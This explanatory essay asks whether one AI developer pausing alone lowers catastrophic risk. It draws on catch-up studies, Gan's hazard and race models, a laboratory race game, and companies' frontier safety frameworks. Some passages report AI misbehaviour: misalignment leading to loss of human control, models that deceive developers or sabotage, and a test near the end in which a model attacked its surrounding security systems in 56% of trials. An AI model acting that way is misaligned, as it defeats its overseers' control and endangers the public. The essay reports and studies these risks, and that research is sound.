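Competitors can sometimes reproduce a method once they know that it works. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it had done so. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), competitors had long suspected that the approach would work, and OpenAI's success confirmed it. A halted leader no longer provides such confirmation, but other developers also draw on each other's work. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques, and DeepSeek built smaller versions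 of R1 on Meta's Llama models.

Followers also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the model scored 0.8% without further training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning written out by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so a leader can't prevent distillation by showing only summaries. The advantage was much smaller on a harder set of mathematics problems, where the model scored 11% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on the frontier models' reasoning. The experiment shows that distillation can transfer skill, but a small model's results on arithmetic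 are a poor guide to how much a developer a few months behind the frontier can gain.

Followers evidently think the gain is worth some effort. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A pause doesn't end this if the leader keeps selling access to its existing model, as most companies would want to do for the revenue.

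There is less evidence on staff moves and theft. Arbel and Tokson list the poaching of researchers among the ways AI advances spread, and they mention at least one known breach in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company, but neither fact is enough to estimate how fast advances spread. Gan's equation also fits stolen weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) badly, because it assumes that copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, whereas a thief who gets the weights closes it in a day. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a hostile state, so China could obtain their most advanced models soon after they exist. By its reasoning, pausing to improve security could leave the companies with a larger lead than racing would.

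### Computing power or copied methods?

If progress comes mainly from larger computers, a rival that has them can advance without the leader. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested that premise on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the computing power used to train it, its release date and its developer.

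At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period had used almost 5,000 times as much computing power as the best model at the start, while improvements in methods shared across the field were worth only another factor of 7.5. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, with shared and company-specific techniques contributing about equally.

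This suggests a low *u* for a well-equipped rival at the frontier and a higher one for a developer with fewer chips. But it doesn't establish either value, because Mertens and colleagues count training on another model's outputs as part of a developer's own technique, and so don't separate copying from invention. Their data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in the matter, also calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models.

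*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards (2026)* tests this more directly by comparing each developer's new model with its previous one, skill by skill. Developers improved most in the skills where they lagged. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would diminishing returns, since a weak skill is easier to improve than a strong one. To distinguish the two, the paper tests whether a stronger rival in a given skill predicts a stronger new model, after controlling for the developer's own previous score. Gan's equation implies that it should, but the paper found no evidence that it does.

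This is evidence against heavy copying, but it isn't decisive, because the study is observational and can't identify the mechanism. The study also filters out anything that raises all skills in the same quarter, as an idea such as reasoning training would have.

### How fast followers match an existing model

Matching the level a halted leader has already reached is easier than going beyond it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis index fell between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores, it tracks the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median decline was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave almost 60. The older standard estimate,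 which covers only pre-training, is a factor of about 3 a year.

At a factor of 16, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a given model in about ten months. This would take under seven months at a factor of 60 and about two years at a factor of 3.

The estimates are uncertain. Results for individual scores range from a factor of 2 to 30,000 a year, and the author expects 20 overall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One critic argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had driven the result because they got their scores by using enormous computing power inefficiently. The critic withdrew the claim after the author reran the analysis without those models, which lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. Other objections still stand, namely that later models may do better partly because developers tune them to the tests, and that reasoning models need less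 computing power for training because they use more for each answer. Yet the critic agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up, and made a forecast that implies a factor of about 13 over the following year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more, though relaxing the statistical assumptions can change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. That would make distillation more important, because a leader's model can generate good training data for its followers.

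All of this makes a lead of many years over a determined follower unlikely. The measured rates don't determine *u*, because they combine what followers copied with what they worked out for themselves.

### Does copying really slow down near the end?

Gan's result also depends on how quickly copying closes the gap as the gap shrinks. If copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, the last part takes longest. This is plausible when the last part consists of the secrets the leader guards most closely.

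Copying could instead work with a fixed delay. Suppose every advance the leader makes reaches the follower six months later, however close the two are. If the leader halts, the follower keeps moving at full speed for six months and then draws level, even though it copied everything. The four months between o1 and R1 look more like a fixed delay than a gradual slowdown in copying. So a high share of copying gives the leader extra time only if the copying also slows down as the follower gets close.

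### Who still needs the leader?

The evidence supports two opposite expectations about a halt. One is that stopping the leader slows everyone who copies it. The AI Futures Project expects that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A shortage of chips makes followers more dependent on the leader. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that the largest ones took large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. A follower without that computing power would struggle to make such advances and would have to wait for someone else to make them.

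The other expectation is that rivals at the frontier no longer need the leader. They have similar computing power and their own researchers, and they sometimes lead in particular skills, so they could continue at nearly full speed during a halt. The evidence fits this view better for the top American companies than for Chinese and open-weight developers, which more plausibly depend on the leader. A RAND report on the economics of early leads describes a related disagreement over the longer term. Some expect imitation to eventually eliminate any lead and are unsure only how quickly, while others think sufficiently advanced AI could let a leader make its advantage permanent.

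A leader can also reduce the copying while it pauses. *Two AI Metrics Diverged (2026)* models how smaller AI models catch up with the frontier. It assumes that better methods reach every developer, but acknowledges that companies may keep some of them secret, which would slow the catch-up considerably. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

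This is consistent with the earlier table, in which followers that copied less caught up sooner. Those followers had kept pace without copying because their own research was stronger. A follower with weak research that suddenly loses access to the leader's work has nothing to make up for the loss.

### One leader and one follower

Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario and says testing it requires empirical measurements. Gan is the sole author of the working paper and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked the output. Readers can verify the catch-up formula by hand in a few lines. The simulated results, including the 0.86% threshold, are harder to check and depend on more assumptions. One is that the follower never reacts to the halt, either by slowing down or by investing more.

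The model has only one follower, which is its most important simplification for a company that pauses alone. Suppose an American company halts with a near-equal American rival seven weeks behind it and a Chinese developer six months behind, and suppose the Chinese developer gets 80% of its progress by copying whoever is in front. The American rival catches up after about eight weeks, when the Chinese developer's pace has fallen by only about a fifth. The Chinese developer then has a moving leader to copy again, and its pace starts to recover.

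## Does one developer's pause lower the risk for everyone?

A leading developer that pauses can stay ahead for weeks or months, but the pause makes the world safer only if the developer uses the time to make a catastrophe less likely and its rivals don't cancel out the gain. Four companion papers by Gan quantify both conditions. They share one rule for how danger builds up and take their main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Their percentages illustrate the arguments and are not forecasts.

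### How danger builds up

The scenario starts when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, attributes to misalignment. The danger per month, or hazard, is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

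where *h* is the danger of having a model of the present capability in use. It accrues every month, because a misaligned model gets more chances to act the longer it runs. *k* is the danger of each step up in capability, since nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model, and *v* is the speed of advance. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger for present and later models alike.

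A developer that halves its speed still takes the same steps, so the total danger from steps stays the same. But it spends twice as long at each capability level, which doubles the danger from holding models. A steady slowdown therefore raises the total risk unless safety research reduces the risk by at least as much.

The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan sets this probability at 75% for a lab at full speed, so *H* is about 1.39. Half of *H* comes from holding models and half from steps. Three-quarters of *H* builds up in the last three months, when capability is high and rising fast.

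Each month, a lab that spends 5% of its computing power on safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If it also moves the 50% it was using for capability research into safety, it learns only 2.16 times as fast, because safety research has diminishing returns.

Suppose a lab with no rivals pauses in this way for the first 12 months, then follows its original path a year late. The pause adds 12 × 0.086 × 2.16, or about 2.2, to *S*. That multiplies all later hazard by about 0.11, cutting it from 1.39 to 0.15. Holding the first model for a year adds 0.01 of hazard, which brings the total to 0.16. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls from 75% to 15%.

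That result depends heavily on the 8.3%, and nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. Gan inferred the figure from a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The group thinks outside assessors and a government cap on risk would cut the probability to about 40%, and Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause. Gan also assumes that knowledge grows smoothly, but repairing one flaw may bring no benefit until the repair works, so a pause that ends early could do little to lower the risk.

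### A leader with one slower follower

Gan applies this hazard rule to the leader and follower from the catch-up calculation, two countries six months apart. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, it is 29%. If both pause that long, it is 27%.

On these figures, a leader gains almost as much by pausing alone as it would from an agreement of the same length, because the follower falls behind again after the pause. The follower catches up in month 12, just as the leader restarts, but then has nobody left to copy and advances at only about 13% of the leader's pace. In the model, the leader finishes at about month 23, well before the follower.

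Gan assumes this first arrival ends the danger from both countries, for instance because the winner intervenes defensively. Under this assumption, a follower with a badly misaligned model does little damage because it runs out of time. Gan acknowledges that this is an assumption and also reports the probabilities without it, where each country's danger continues until its own AI is finished.

| Who pauses | First arrival ends all danger | Each country's danger runs to the end |
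|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 99% |
| Leader, 12 months, freed computers serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader, 12 months, freed computers do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both, 24 months, with safety research | 7% | 79% |

Without the assumption, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. The pause cuts the risk from the leader's own model to about 20%, but a combined risk of 94% implies that the risk from the follower's model alone is above 90%. Even if both countries pause for two years, the probability is 79%, because the follower resumes afterwards and still learns slowly.

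How much the pause helps therefore depends on what the follower learns. These figures also let each country's danger run to the end:

| Follower's safety knowledge | Both race | Leader pauses for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Grows half as fast as the leader's | 99% | 94% |
| Grows as fast as the leader's | 94% | 62% |
| Grows half as fast, but the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress | 94% | 47% |

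A pause gains 5 points when the leader keeps its knowledge to itself, and 47 when the follower adopts half of that knowledge. The middle row shows a weaker effect, in which the follower has less to copy, so it advances more slowly and has more time to do its own safety research.

Slowing down at the wrong time can raise the combined risk. Gan tests a rule that caps the leader's hazard each month, which slows the leader mainly near the end. For the leader's model alone, the cap lowers the risk from 75% to 65%. With a racing follower, it raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%, even if the first arrival ends the danger, because the follower catches up while both have highly capable models.

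The 29% also depends on how long the scenario lasts. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the best pause the leader can make alone leaves 49%.

A leading developer can also do more safety research without slowing its capability work, by using compute that would otherwise serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), this lowers a single lab's risk from 75% to 51%. That is a smaller reduction than a one-year pause achieves in the same scenario, but the lab keeps its lead.

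### Three equal labs

A company that pauses alone usually has a rival much less than six months behind. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three identical labs. Each chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, and one of them wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all are level. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

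Gan asks how much one extra month of delay would have to reduce total hazard before a lab accepted it. If one rule bound all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A lab deciding alone would need a reduction of about 0.083. That includes the same 0.0025 for later profits, 0.005 because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and 0.075 because a month's delay gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

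The labs therefore put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk. The common rule that is best for them jointly allows 0.06%, stretches the period to 69 months and leaves a 6% risk. The racing speed is not a finding, since Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the labs would put in half. If one lab restrains itself while the other two respond as they like, the results are:

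| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one lab almost stops on its own, it achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of this comes from the lab's own restraint, which removes nearly all of its third of the hazard and would lower the risk to about 61% if the rivals changed nothing. The rivals also slow down from 50% to 35%, which lowers the risk by another four points.

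The rivals slow down because their prospects have improved. With one competitor nearly out of contention, each of the others wins about half the time instead of a third. A month's head start now shifts the odds slightly more, which is a reason to speed up, but each lab also has more to lose in a catastrophe, and that effect is larger.

When one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it. If the prize is worth less than three times as much, they speed up. In Gan's baseline it is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals don't respond to slight restraint and slow down only when the restraint is large.

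### Which result fits a company that pauses?

The leader's pause cuts the risk from 80% to 29%. The single lab's restraint is far more drastic and lasts for years, but it cuts the risk only from 75% to 57%. One reason is that the leader moves its freed computers into safety research, while the restrained lab keeps safety research at 5% and gives the rest to customers. In the two-country model, a leader that gives its computers to customers lowers the risk only to 71%.

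The other reason is that the leader, which outruns its follower after the pause, is assumed to end the danger for everyone. No lab in the three-way contest can do that, and each adds to the danger until it finishes.

The contest among equals better describes a pause by one American company, because that company's nearest rival is so close. The two-country model is closer to a halt by all American developers with China following, so its 29% should not be quoted in favour of a pause by one company.

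The 57% doesn't apply directly here either, because it describes lasting restraint. A lab that pauses for six weeks and resumes with the same flaw only postpones its share of the danger. The contest model also adds up the labs' hazards as if they were separate. If all three labs' AI models have the same flaw, and the first to cross the danger level causes the catastrophe, removing one lab removes less than a third of the danger. However, the contest model could also understate the benefit of restraint, because it leaves out any safety knowledge the restrained lab might pass on, which made the largest difference in the two-country case.

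### The overhang objection

Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so when the pause ends, the developer can use all of it at once and move through the next levels of capability very fast. Critics of pausing call this a compute overhang. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project warns that computers left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

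Gan's model includes this feature. After a 12-month pause at the start, the lab has four times the computing power it would originally have had at that level, and it does research twice as fast. Its advantage over the original schedule shrinks to about 35% by the end. It finishes in month 23, so the 12-month pause delays the finish by only about five months.

In the model, however, this faster progress lowers the risk. The lab takes the same steps as before, so the danger from taking them doesn't change, but it spends less time holding the later, more dangerous AI models. Gan isolates the effect with a pause in which safety research teaches the lab nothing. Twelve months of waiting at the start add 0.028 to the total hazard, but faster progress later removes 0.201, so the risk falls from 75% to about 70%.

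The benefit disappears if the lab pauses late, when the model it is holding is already dangerous. How late is too late depends on what the lab learns:

| What the lab learns during the pause | Does it advance faster afterwards? | Latest start that still lowers risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (12-month pause) | Yes | Month 12.8 |
| Half the usual rate; all computers serve customers | No | Month 14.8 |
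| The usual rate | No | Month 15.9 |
| 2.16 times the usual rate; research computers do safety work | No | Month 16.7 |

These dates apply to a single lab without rivals that keeps its model in use during the pause. At the end of the scenario, just holding the model adds a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month. A developer that also switched the model off could avoid much of that danger. The dates are therefore a much stronger argument against a late pause that leaves the model running than against a late shutdown.

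They are also relevant to the advice in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* to save most of the lead until AI can do much of the safety research. In Gan's baseline, the best time to start a 12-month safety pause is at the beginning. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of the early knowledge becomes outdated as models change, the best start moves to month 9.2. Under these assumptions, which favour waiting, a pause at month 9.2 leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. A lab that waited past about month 16 would lose far more than those three percentage points.

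The reply to the overhang objection assumes that the monthly danger of advancing is proportional to speed. Gan acknowledges that if the danger rose faster than speed, the catch-up could add risk. For example, if doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly danger, the lab would make the same progress in half the time, but its total danger from advancing would double. This worry is reasonable because testers need time with each new model, however soon the next one is ready.

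The model also assumes that the computers arrive whether or not the lab pauses. But a lab that stops improving its products may not be able to afford to double its computing power every six months. The overhang would then be smaller, and the lab would be less likely to regain its place.

### How rivals respond to risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how the value of finishing first can weaken a team's incentive to be careful. Each team can gain by cutting corners even when doing so makes a disaster more likely. If one developer pauses, a rival may therefore see a chance to win rather than use the relief from competitive pressure to become safer.

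In later models, the response depends on how dangerous the technology is. Gan describes one by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder to hold back. By that reasoning, a pause is more likely to slow others if it convinces them that the danger is serious.

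Better safety research can also make labs less cautious. In Gan's contest, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept putting 50% of their computing power into capability research. But because development is now safer, they raise that share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%, so about a quarter of the gain is lost. A developer that pauses, finds a better method and shares it with everyone should expect labs to offset some of the benefit in this way, though most of it remains.

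### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that labs calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company developing a technology in competition with one other player. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time:

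| Player's choice | Steps forward | Payoff if the rival chooses Safe | Payoff if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had advanced further won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

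Both of the study's main preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The result in the title comes from a later exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they trailed. One step behind, a player with an otherwise 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 57% chance. The evidence for this is thin, with a *p*-value of 0.048 in a model that includes the player's first-round choice and 0.113 in one that leaves it out. After a player's own Unsafe move, the association reverses, and players further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

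The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. The result held in both models (*p* = 0.001 and 0.002). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even this is an association, because each choice reflects the whole history of the game.

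The experiment is weak evidence about companies. Its participants were individuals playing a short game against one opponent, though they weren't the students who usually take part in such games. An AI company has several rivals, often can't see what they are doing, and has to consider its board, investors, regulators and reputation. Every participant also faced a rival, so the study can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

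One AI company would want another to slow down mainly to avoid a disaster caused by the other. The game leaves out this risk, because any setback hurts only the player who suffers it. If both players choose Unsafe, each earns 2 points in the round, twice as much as if both choose Safe. The game also gives players no way to stop, since Safe still moves them forward.

If companies behaved like these players, a pause would have some good effects on rivals. They would see a cautious move and be less far behind, and both conditions were associated with safer choices, except among players who had just chosen Unsafe. But the developer that paused would fall behind and face the most pressure to cut corners when it resumed, perhaps by declaring the repair finished too early.

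## What have developers promised to do if rivals keep going?

A developer that expects pressure from rivals can commit itself in advance by publishing the conditions under which it will stop. Anthropic did this in September 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that have published such documents, called frontier safety frameworks. A framework names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and describes the protections the company intends to have in place before it builds or releases such a model.

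The documents are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own. Their value as promises depends on what triggers a pause, which work stops, who decides, and whether the promise still holds when rivals keep going.

### Anthropic's promise and its replacement

Anthropic's original policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

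Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, and has revised the policy four times since. In the latest version (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic says the old policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

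The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the second, more demanding list, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out three situations in which the conduct of rivals does create an obligation:

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises | Does it promise to stop? |
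|---|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
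| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic thinks stopping alone could make the world less safe in that situation, and it promises no delay there. It does say it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic added that statement in April 2026 and described that month's changes as mostly clarifications.

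A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, if better methods and more computing power normally improve AI's effective computing power ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would improve it 81-fold, as much as two ordinary years. In July the company clarified that the overall rate has to rise, so a model doesn't qualify if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much.

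A model can be seriously misaligned long before it reaches that bar. For misaligned models with access to sensitive systems, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It firmly plans to describe its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk in public Risk Reports, which it issues every three to six months. So if Anthropic found that its best model was misaligned, the policy would require it to report the problem but would leave whether to stop to its judgment.

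The requirement for clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model narrows the promise further. Such evidence is hard to get because a leader can't see its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgment.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, normally decide whether development may continue. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of competitors, explain any benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules make it harder for Anthropic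 to quietly use rivals as an excuse, though the people who apply them still work for the company or oversee it.

### OpenAI's duty to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sounds firmer. It sets High and Critical thresholds for AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Both are defined by severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to such harm much easier, and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold could open a new route.

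OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. After that, the safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during any further development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

OpenAI writes the standard itself, so it controls when the halt ends. The framework it published in April 2025 listed detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, noted that the responses to Critical thresholds "are not yet specified". OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

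OpenAI's halt, like Anthropic's, depends on a model's capability rather than on misalignment alone. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up research enough to produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A model that deceives its developers but falls short of every Critical threshold doesn't trigger the halt. OpenAI does, however, require safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale.

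If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, its rival clause lets it lower its own requirements in the same area. It must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are. The clause doesn't mention the halt, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards, so a lower requirement could presumably end it sooner.

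OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that recommends what to do. The chief executive or their delegate decides, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse a decision through its Safety and Security Committee.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that could automate AI research, together with evidence about rivals | A Critical capability in biology or chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement |
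| What stops | Development and deployment, as needed | Further development |
| What ends the pause | A strong safety argument, protections that match careful rivals', or the loss of a significant lead | A specified Critical standard, after which safeguards must reduce the risk |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if rivals' risk is central to the case | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
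| What careless rivals change | In a close race, the promise doesn't apply | OpenAI may weaken its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |

OpenAI's requirements stay in force unless it can confirm that a rival is being careless. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. So if neither company knows what its rivals are doing, OpenAI must still meet its requirements, but Anthropic is not bound to delay.

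### What the other companies promise

Some of the remaining frameworks also took other companies' conduct into account. Under Meta's, from February 2025, staff were to stop developing any model that reached the critical level. But a model counted as critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model might no longer qualify if a rival had an equally dangerous one. Google DeepMind wrote the same month that its decision to adopt the protections it recommended might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In August 2025, xAI made deployment conditional on numerical limits, such as a model answering fewer than one in 20 requests for dangerous information, which can delay a release without stopping training.

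Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was the policy for halting development, which would ideally commit the company to pause development or deployment if it can't put the required controls in place, and to stay paused until it can. Four developers tied for the highest score on this criterion, 50%. Most companies keep the decision open with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it often isn't clear who could veto the decision.

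Halting policies scored well compared with the rest of the documents. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment appeared on paper, and they caution that this may not reflect what a company does. Their scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite by two months, so the 34% is for a policy that still contained the old pause promise.

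Several of the twelve measure their own risk against competitors' risk. According to the study, this could let standards weaken across the industry, and some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification.

The frameworks have some legal force. SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. It remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computers, and the risk of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less.

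### The first model at the Critical level

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its halt clause to a real model, GPT-6 Astra. While the company was preparing the model, its tests showed a large increase in hacking ability. On August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when told only the goal.

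| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework |
| August 28 | Restarted a large RL run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | Named Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. By mid-August, some of the model's training and testing met the new security standards and could go ahead, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

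Whether a partial pause was enough depends on when the duty to halt began. On a lenient reading, it began on September 1, when OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published that day, OpenAI said it had already strengthened the isolation of its training systems, expanded its monitoring and set stricter alignment requirements. If those measures met the standard for a Critical model, OpenAI had no remaining reason to halt.

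On a stricter reading, the duty to halt began when Astra acquired the capability, which must have been before the announcement and may have been before August 7. OpenAI should then have stopped all further development until it had specified a Critical standard. The stricter controls of early August might count as that standard, but OpenAI described them only in general terms, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it seems not to have published a revision by the time it released the model. Outsiders can't tell when Astra acquired the capability or when OpenAI adopted the standard, so they can't work out how long the halt should have lasted.

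The second duty was to reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently during development and before release. OpenAI offers some evidence that it did. It gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never tried. Help Net Security reports that monitoring, one of the new protections, adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

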